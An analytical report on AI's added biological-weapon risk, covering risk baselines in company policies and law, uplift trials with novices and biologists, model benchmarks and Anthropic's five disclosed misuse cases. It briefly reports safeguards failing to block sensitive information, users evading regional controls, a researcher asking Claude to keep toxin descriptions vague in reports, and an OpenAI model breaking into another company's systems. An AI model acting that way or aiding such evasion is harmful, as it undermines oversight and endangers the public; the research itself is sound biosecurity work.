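How much AI raises the likelihood of an existing danger depends on which obstacles it removes. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of attempts a year (N), the chance that each succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h), much the same quantities that Murray and colleagues use. When an attack has several stages, P is the product of the probabilities of completing each stage, given success in the earlier ones.

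Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has an 80% chance of finding and understanding the necessary information and then a 1% chance of succeeding at the physical work, which makes the overall chance 0.8%. A perfect chatbot that helped only with information would raise the 80% to 100% and the overall chance to 1%, a relative increase of a quarter. This is the sceptical argument in its strongest form, because if getting information was never much of an obstacle, help with it can't make a large difference.

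Now suppose that the chatbot adds no information but coaches the novice well enough to raise the chance of succeeding at the physical work from 1% to 5%. The overall chance of success rises fivefold, from 0.8% to 4%. That ratio is the same whether or not the danger already existed. The harder the physical work is, the more that help with it can raise the risk.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that AI can't help with hands-on work. In 2024 this was mostly an assumption. Peppin and colleagues themselves noted that few studies had examined whether chatbots could help people solve problems in the laboratory, and that they knew of none linking better access to information with success at later stages. Controlled trials have since tested novices in real laboratories, and their results are more direct evidence about this claim than any reasoning about public information.

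The estimate of 30,000 capable people also supports a different conclusion from the review's. If the world is safe because so few people have the skills, spreading the skills makes it less safe. Suppose, again with an invented number, that AI gave them to one in every 100,000 people. In a world of eight billion, that would add 80,000 capable people to the existing 30,000, for a total of 110,000. Most of the original 30,000 have spent years in institutions where colleagues might notice something wrong, but many of the newcomers would not have.

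Amodei makes a similar reply to the sceptics, arguing that AI could give the ability to cause harm to people who have had only the motive. On this view, an average over the whole population is misleading, because AI adds most to the risk if it helps the few people who already want to cause harm. The historical record doesn't show how many such people there are.

AI could also raise the number of attempts without making anyone more capable. Batalis observes that the perception that chatbots lower the barriers could itself attract people who had assumed biological weapons were out of their reach. In the invented example, if twice as many people tried and the chatbot helped only with information, the risk would be 2.5 times as high (2 × 1.25). A trial that measures how well volunteers do a task would not detect the doubling. The effect on total harm is harder to guess, because someone a chatbot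 misleads into attempting a biological attack may waste years they would otherwise have spent on an easier kind of attack.

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes the barriers to bioterrorism as already falling and predicts that AI will speed this up. If so, a chatbot that gave the same help every year could add more risk each year, because that help would be more useful as the other obstacles shrank.

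### Many small additions

The "boiling frog" problem arises when developers compare each new model with the ones already on the market. A fuller example, with invented numbers, shows how a release rule can allow this. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe is 0.10% without AI. A rule allows a company to release a model if it raises the risk by no more than 15% above the level existing models have already produced. Three companies each release two models a year, and every release raises the risk by 12%.

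| Releases so far | Increase from the latest release | Yearly chance | Multiple of the risk without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.11% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.16% | 1.6 |
| 6 (one year) | 12% | 0.20% | 2.0 |
| 12 (two years) | 12% | 0.39% | 3.9 |
| 18 (three years) | 12% | 0.77% | 7.7 |

After three years the risk is nearly eight times what it was, and no company has broken the rule. Each release also adds more risk than the one before. The eighteenth adds about 0.08 percentage points, almost seven times as much as the first, although both count as a 12% increase. The fourth release would have failed a rule that capped the risk at 50% above the level without AI.

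Small steps are also hard to measure. Suppose the 12% came entirely from raising novices' success rate at some task from 5% to 5.6%. A trial would need about 22,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Twelve such steps would raise the success rate to about 19.5%, and a trial comparing that with the original 5% would need only about 80 people in each group. A company that tests each model only against its predecessor could honestly report "no significant increase" twelve times in a row while the success rate almost quadrupled.

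The problem can occur even without gradual growth. Suppose four companies sell equally capable models, an attacker needs only one of them, and having at least one available raises the risk by 0.4 percentage points. Taking one model off the market would not lower the risk, because the attacker could use another. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its model adds no risk given the other three, even though the four together add 0.4 points. Because added risks measured this way don't sum to the total, a regulator with all four reports would still not know how much risk the models add together.

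Looking at rivals' models is nevertheless useful when deciding whether to release a particular model. If an equally dangerous model is free to download, keeping a new one off the market may protect nobody and would deprive people of whatever good it could do. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists closed models and older technologies as alternative points of comparison for open ones. Kapoor and colleagues favour checking how well the safeguards on closed models work rather than assuming that closed releases are safer.

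Comparing a new model with what is already available becomes a problem when the comparison also determines how much risk is acceptable. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the best closed models. As closed models improve, open models can become more dangerous each year without triggering that level of testing. The paper also recognises that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm will follow, because users can later remove an open model's safety training by training it further.

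### Baselines in company policies and laws

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains both a fixed baseline and a moving one. The fixed baseline, which stays the same as new chatbots are released, determines when a model needs strong safeguards. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

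The framework also limits the dangers it tracks to those that are "net new", meaning outcomes that people could not bring about with existing tools. This rule resembles the sceptical argument, but OpenAI defines it more carefully, counting an outcome as new if it could not have happened at the same scale, at the same cost or through the same kind of attacker. If a novice can suddenly do what only an expert could do in 2021, the danger is new under this definition, even though experts have been capable of it for decades.

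A fixed date becomes harder to apply as time passes. Researchers running a trial in 2026 can't easily give the control group the internet of 2021, so OpenAI has to estimate what a novice could have done in 2021, and that estimate involves more guesswork each year.

OpenAI's safety advisers use the moving baseline when deciding how strong safeguards must be, by taking into account the risk from other companies' models. A separate clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To use the clause, OpenAI must find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

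Those conditions rule out a race all the way to the bottom, but they still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose that its safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could go down to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It also might not find it hard to conclude that this adds little to overall risk, since attackers could use the rival's model anyway. If every company had the same clause, the least careful developer of a powerful model would in effect set the minimum for all of them.

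This framework may not last much longer. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI considered it out of date, after one of its models broke into another company's systems and another approached the highest threshold for cyberattacks. But OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI described further rules for documenting safety during training as work in progress. The reasons for the rewrite concerned cyberattacks and control over models, so it is hard to say what will happen to the 2021 baseline for biology.

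OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document keeps the 2021 baseline for its middle tier of biological risk. The lowest tier covers models that offer "minimal advantage" over public information or search engines, or only minor help to experts. Its examples include step-by-step guidance and help with common failures, so OpenAI evidently regards a fair amount of practical assistance as close to what the public can already find.

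Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy sets its threshold by the amount of harm. Anterola and colleagues quote its wording for cyberattacks: to reach the threshold, a model must provide "sufficient uplift" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". They classify the policy as comparing the model with a world without generative AI, so the availability of a rival's chatbot would not reduce the uplift counted. They also point out that a model could cross OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks, which depends on what a model can do, without reaching Google DeepMind's.

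Anthropic's approach has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of its policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The company also publishes regular risk reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says these are meant to be candid about the overall risk even when a model adds little to what rivals have already released. That would help with the problem of the four accurate reports of zero marginal risk, if the estimates of total risk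 are reliable.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that a model would "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. A contribution can be material even if the harm would have happened without it. For example, a chatbot that guided an attacker through every stage would have contributed materially even if the attacker could have used a different chatbot. The law, as signed in September 2025, also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind chatbots. A company can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that its model's answers add nothing.

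| Rule | Wording | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High threshold for biology | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, clause on rivals | No meaningful increase in overall risk | Risk with a rival's model already released |
| OpenAI, lowest tier for biology | "minimal advantage" | Public information or search engines |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | "sufficient uplift" | A world without generative AI |
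| SB 53, exclusion for public information | "substantially similar form" | Sources other than foundation models |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI works differently, since companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria. OpenAI describes the biological risk, in a document it wrote partly for this purpose, as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". That description includes no date or product as a baseline, and the 2021 baseline appears only in OpenAI's own tiers.

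The laws have also made the companies' wording matter more. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The paper scored twelve companies' frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which the paper warned could let standards weaken across the industry over time.

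None of the quoted phrases about uplift includes a number, so two companies could look at the same trial, in which chatbots raised novices' success from 5% to 8%, and disagree about whether the help was "meaningful" or "sufficient" even if both read their own policies correctly. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard, based on expected harm, that outsiders could check. They produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks but found the evidence on biological risk too limited to support any.

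## Controlled trials of what AI adds to people's abilities

In controlled trials so far, AI has helped novices a great deal with problems they can solve at a computer, but its benefit in the laboratory is much less clear. However, the main laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and researchers who reviewed its records in 2026 think bad advice from those models may partly explain the result.

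### The internet as a control group

The control group represents baseline risk by showing what people can do without the AI. In biosecurity trials, it usually has a search engine, online textbooks and videos. If it had no sources, the measured effect of the chatbot would include help that people could already get from sites such as Wikipedia.

A chatbot might still help people more than the internet alone. Anthropic points out that websites often contradict each other and can't help in real time when someone gets stuck on an unfamiliar procedure. A trial whose control group uses only the internet measures how much the chatbot adds. Random assignment matters too, because more capable or motivated people might otherwise choose the chatbot and make it look more useful than it is.

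Some trials instead compare a new model with an older one. They measure only what the new model adds, so they have the same weakness as a company policy with a moving baseline.

It is also becoming hard to give control groups internet access without AI, since search engines now put AI summaries above their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, in which the organisers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and on the network. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

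The organisers also blocked email and messaging and banned posting questions on forums. This kept outside experts from influencing the result, but it may have made AI look more useful than it would be to someone with a knowledgeable friend, because a chatbot partly replaces such a friend.

### Small trials from 2024 and 2025

The first trials tested written attack plans. In a 2024 red-team study by the research organisation RAND, teams playing attackers had either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the teams with a chatbot did not produce significantly more viable plans. They used public chatbots, which refused some requests, so the study tested the safeguards as well as the models' knowledge.

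OpenAI's trial, also from 2024, avoided that problem by using a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Half of the 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and half were students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced gains that large.

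Anthropic found more in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe the uplift as notable and add that it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules. They also criticise the tiny groups. Small as it was, this was the only such trial that the Future of Life Institute listed for seven leading developers in July 2025. (It listed none for OpenAI, so it evidently didn't count the 2024 trial.)

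Laboratory studies were rarer and no bigger. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot with ten novices at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2025. The participants with AI did better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with only ten people, nothing short of a very large effect could have been. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a small laboratory study by the company that found no evidence of uplift, and notes that all the participants did "surprisingly well", including those who had only the internet. When nearly everyone in the control group succeeds, AI has little room to improve the results, so a study like this can't show much either way.

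### The Active Site trial

The trial that Hong and colleagues describe was far larger. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 novices, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Over eight weeks, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and worked on five tasks chosen to resemble work with viruses. They received goals and safety training but no instructions. The trial mainly measured how many people completed all three "core" tasks.

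Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from. The team had registered its main comparison in advance, so it couldn't choose a more favourable one afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the funders. It could comment on the design but had no authority over it.

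Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), and so did five people without it (6.6%).

The other results were more favorable to AI. People who had it did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant across all participants. The largest difference was 68.8% against 55.3%, on a task that the AI group also finished about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. However, one significant result among this many comparisons is not very strong evidence.

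Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the control group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets ahead early will usually still be ahead several steps later. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started and make progress, even if it rarely helped them finish.

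Between the second week and the last week, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. On the one task with enough successes to check, those who used AI more did no better than those who used it less.

### What nine successes can rule out

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Active Site had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With a gap of about that size, around 75 people in each group would have given 90% power. But only nine people finished, and a trial with so few successes can miss a large effect. Outside forecasters also overestimated the completion rates, expecting 12% in the control group and 27% in the AI group.

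Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have missed a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

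The trial does rule out a very high success rate with AI. Four of the 77 novices who had AI succeeded, so the interval for the true rate runs from about 1.4% to 13%, far below the 40% that the organisers had planned for. This is reassuring about the chatbots of mid-2025, which clearly did not make most novices competent in eight weeks. It is less reassuring about risk, because AI could double the number of novices capable of the work even if most still failed, for example by raising the success rate from 6% to 12%.

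Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence the estimate is 1.32, and the interval again includes no effect. The researchers chose this analysis only after the trial, because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The best guess is a modest gain, but the results are also consistent with no gain or a doubling.

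A firmer answer would require a much bigger trial. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing from a baseline rate of 6.6%. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. At the same cost per person, a trial with 800 people would cost about $10 million. Easier tasks or more time would increase statistical power more cheaply, since more people would finish.

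### Larger gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices with models from the same period and found a much larger effect, but their tasks involved no laboratory work. The novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours allowed for some sets. Ten of the 57 novices had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 knew some science and programming, and most did one long task, either with or without AI.

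The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, gives the underlying accuracy as 17% with AI and 5% without. Accuracy was therefore 3.4 times as high with AI, so the 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The gain is large on either measure, but the novices with AI still got most answers wrong. *Novice Uplift?* also reports that the results were noisiest on the task closest to actual misuse.

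Experts had answered four of the eight problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three of those. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the comparison less striking. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were evidently not using them as well as they could have. Safeguards made little difference, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the sensitive information they needed.

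This trial has weaknesses that Active Site's doesn't. Ten people supplied all the answers to the shorter questions, and a few participants found some of the questions posted online. Participants also necessarily knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, though that was true of Active Site's trial too. None of this seems likely to explain a fourfold difference.

The choice of models can't explain the contrast with the laboratory trial either, because both trials included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, which would support the sceptics. The popularity of YouTube at Active Site also fits this explanation, since videos can demonstrate techniques that chatbots can only describe.

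Hong and colleagues offer two further explanations, that novices may not know what to ask and that they may not notice when an answer is wrong. Another of their findings counts against the tacit-knowledge explanation. In the control group, 55% completed a task that the organisers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

### Wrong advice from the 2025 models

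Finding out why people failed meant reading what the chatbots had told them. In February 2026, METR had asked how anyone could search hundreds of pages of transcripts for bad advice. In November, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported on an attempt by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which included a close look at one of the three core tasks.

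That task began with planning at a computer, where participants had to choose materials and a method before any practical work. According to the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task, so it looked as though the other 44 had known what to do but lacked the practical skill.

The participants' notebooks, however, showed that many had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method, which left 29 with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded (41%), about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

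| People with AI, on one core task | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable choice before the practical work | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate in the practical work | 21% | 41% |

The chatbots were part of the cause. Hong and colleagues had already noted that the models often gave wrong answers on this task. It was also the only one of the five tasks that the AI group completed less often than the control group, by a small margin.

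If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done. Completing this task was also only one part of the main outcome. Still, by this calculation, better advice could have made a considerable difference even if nobody's manual skill had improved.

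AI advice has improved since then. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. Novices write many such questions, so the second improvement may help them more than it helps experts. A repeat of the trial could well find greater uplift, because a control group with the same internet would do about as well as before.

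It is hard to say how much greater. The original trial's main finding was a gap between the answers a model can give and what novices achieve when they use it, so checking that a model now gives the right answer doesn't show how much it would help a novice. Practical skill also still matters, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

The reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring. Some failures that had looked like a lack of practical skill came from errors that newer models make less often. The trial also no longer reflects current AI. Its participants finished in August 2025, its results appeared in February 2026, and the models were more than a year out of date when the reanalysis appeared that November. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

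### Novices and trained people

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to test. Someone with training in biology has less to learn, can tell when a chatbot is wrong and knows what to ask next. They argue that if AI makes anyone dangerous, it will be people who already had most of the skills they needed, and that trials with novices will detect the change too late.

The evidence on trained people comes from written planning exercises. In OpenAI's trial, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but neither gain was statistically significant. In 2026 Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview with PhD-level biologists. Those who had the model scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, nobody produced a complete protocol.

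A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a greater chance of success. In the same summary, the biologists' protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. A single critical failure could be enough to ruin a protocol. If failures were independent and random, about one protocol in 735 would have none at an average of 6.6, and about one in 74 at an average of 4.3. That would be a tenfold increase, but a trial with a few dozen people would probably still not produce a flawless protocol. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, since real failures are not independent and some people make far more than others. The average with Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6, was 5.6, so the averages are either noisy or depend on more than how new a model is.

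The results so far leave a conspicuous gap:

| | Novices | People with biology training |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and problems at a computer | Zhang and colleagues: 4.16 times as accurate (2.63–6.87) | OpenAI, 2024: small gain, not significant. Anthropic, 2026: score of 0.64 against 0.37 |
| Laboratory work | Hong and colleagues: 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (0.74–2.62). Los Alamos: not significant | No result from these trials |

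Active Site's data can't fill the gap because everyone in the trial was close to being a beginner. Within that group, Hong and colleagues checked whether AI gave more help to people with more biology experience and found no sign that it did.

Novices could still matter because there are so many more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 980 novices and 20 trained people attempt an attack, with a 0.1% chance of success for each novice and 10% for each trained person. On average, about one novice and two trained people would succeed. If AI doubled the novices' chance to 0.2%, it would add about one success, the same as if it raised the trained people's chance from 10% to 15%. Which group matters more therefore depends on how many people in each would try, which no trial can measure.

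A better argument for testing trained people is that the answer would be easier to get. With the same invented numbers, a trial would need about 23,500 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, but only about 680 trained people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 15%. That is still a lot of biologists, and they are harder to recruit and more expensive than undergraduates. But trained people would succeed more often, and a trial with too few successes is hard to interpret, as Active Site found.

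In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Neither trial directly tests the first judgment, because someone with a basic technical background probably knows more than most of Active Site's novices and less than the biologists who tested Mythos Preview.

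## Model tests and reported misuse

A trial with human participants takes months, and the models it uses may be out of date before the results appear. Developers therefore rely mainly on tests of the model alone, which they can repeat for every new release. They also have records of what people ask their models to do, and Anthropic published some findings from its records in September 2026.

### Knowing about laboratory work

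The best-known of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 279 questions that virology experts wrote and reviewed. The questions, on laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, cover knowledge that could matter for misuse but leave out openly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one new model's results, therefore treats the score as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

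In 2025 the best models scored higher than the average for virologists who had taken the test. This challenged the sceptics, because troubleshooting is thought to depend on tacit knowledge. But each question describes a problem in words or pictures, so someone has already noticed the problem and decided which details matter. A novice alone in a laboratory has to do both before a chatbot can help.

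The scores are also hard to compare. Of the 279 questions, the Beam developers used only the 107 that don't need images. On a related test about human pathogens, the expert score comes from specialists who each answered a subset of questions chosen for them, while a model answers the full set. A model that beats their average has unusually broad knowledge, but it wouldn't necessarily outscore a team of specialists who can consult one another.

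### Doing the work

SecureBio, which took part in the reanalysis of Active Site's records, built a test called ABC-Bench to measure what AI agents can do as well as what they know. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes three computer tasks, including writing code for a laboratory robot. For comparison, SecureBio gave the same tasks to biologists with doctorates, at least a year of experience in molecular biology and two years of coding.

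Every model beat the median expert on every task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly on every attempt at the robot task. The models did best on the two tasks with published instructions. They did worse on the third, which has none and calls for some originality, and the experts came closest to them on that task. All three tasks involved programming, the experts' most consistent weakness, so part of the gap reflects coding skill rather than biology. SecureBio also suspects that some experts weren't very motivated.

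The robot task was the only one that SecureBio also tried in a real laboratory. An OpenAI model from 2025 wrote the code, a human assistant passed error messages and photographs back to it, and all three attempts worked. Three attempts are a small sample, and a method that works only 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. The result does show that a good score can carry over to real equipment when the task is narrow and a person is there to help. SecureBio concludes that its findings don't show that AI has definitively made biological weapons easier to develop.

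OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, a set of 100 routine tasks that require an agent to interpret raw experimental data. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), OpenAI took the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. OpenAI built the benchmark because existing tests use images chosen for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of ordinary results. GPT-6 Astra improved on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports that models still fall short and that it has yet to build reliable help for the laboratory.

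Choosing what to do next seems harder still. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics, showed AI agents what was known at the time, and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right experiment to run next. The grading treats the laboratory's own decision as correct, though it may not always have been, and each agent tried each task only once.

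One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed. A trained biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't. If the same is true of other laboratory work, current models may help trained people more than novices, though laboratory evidence on trained people is missing.

Some newer tests deal with original research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's model has to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. But with so few results, the test can't detect small improvements.

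New models are not always much more capable than earlier ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's November model was highly capable, but that its changes from earlier models were mixed, with no clear jump in biology.

### Why a high score is weak evidence of added risk

Added risk depends on what people can do with a model, but these tests measure the model alone. Models of the same generation as those that outperformed the virologists gave novices in Active Site's study no measurable advantage on the main outcome. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often did better than novices using them.

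Most of these tests also compare models with experts, but measuring added risk requires comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Even when a model beats an expert from memory, a patient novice might have found the answer anyway if it is on a public website. In ABC-Bench, for example, the models were strongest on the tasks with the best published documentation.

The practical effect of a higher score is hard to estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 20 correct decisions in a row, that any mistake ruins it, and that mistakes are independent. A model that is right 75% of the time would succeed about once in 300 attempts, and one that is right 95% of the time about once in three, so a gain of 20 points would make success about a hundred times more likely. If people notice and correct most mistakes as they go, the same gain might make little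 difference. And if the project usually fails for lack of equipment or manual skill, even a perfect score would change little.

Low scores are more informative, provided the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a subject is unlikely to be much help with it. Testers need versions without safeguards, as SecureBio had for GPT-6.2 Astra, because safeguards can make a model refuse questions it could otherwise answer.

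For several years, low test scores were a reason for confidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that tests of the company's 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, clearly placed them below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company can no longer say this of its current models. That is a good reason to be more careful, but it doesn't show how much the risk has grown.

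### Five disclosed cases

The same publication describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of this kind. Three cases involved viruses, and the other two involved toxins and venoms, which could not cause an epidemic.

All five cases involved working scientists. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm, so it withheld their names, institutions and countries. The work was dual-use, meaning the same knowledge could be used for medicine or weapons. In one of the virus cases, the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

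Anthropic established that the users or their suppliers got round its controls on where people can use Claude, and that several projects had links to state or military institutions. Because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in these places, a scientist there with entirely peaceful aims would also have to get round the controls to use it. That less easily explains why one researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in official progress reports, though this instruction is far from proof of a weapons programme.

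Anthropic argues that a sophisticated group would make its work look innocent, and that some scientists may not know what their research is for. The Soviet programme employed thousands of people who believed they were doing basic or defensive work. This is a good reason not to assume that harmless-looking requests are harmless. It also means that conversation records alone can rarely show whether research is meant for weapons, because an honest vaccine researcher and a careful weapons researcher might leave much the same record.

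The amount of help varied. In one virus case, Anthropic's filters confined the researcher to the company's weakest models over several weeks and thousands of messages, and Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mostly clerical. In another, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. That probably saved an experienced scientist a good deal of time, but it doesn't show that the scientist needed the help.

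Anthropic's filters largely did not hinder the toxin work, as the company had intended. It had designed them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. These users were professionals studying new compounds that might become medicines. Anthropic takes the five cases as evidence that state-linked scientists want its models for dual-use research and will evade its controls to get them. It says it does not take them as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

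### Five out of how many?

The five cases can't be turned into a rate, because Anthropic presented them as notable examples, not as a complete count. The choice of denominator would also be arbitrary. It could be the number of Claude users, biologists who use Claude, conversations about pathogens, or people who want to cause an epidemic, and nobody knows the last number.

The figures Anthropic does publish don't help much. In July, Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June. Its January update (Anthropic, 2026) gave 1.45 million for the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation, so dividing five by either would be meaningless. The nearly eightfold increase could also reflect more users, more fake accounts or better detection, so it doesn't show that misuse rose as much.

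A separate search comes closer to a proper sample because it covered a set period and a defined group. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. But Anthropic chose this group because of existing concerns about it, so the result is weak evidence about everyone else, including the lone novice described in most company thresholds.

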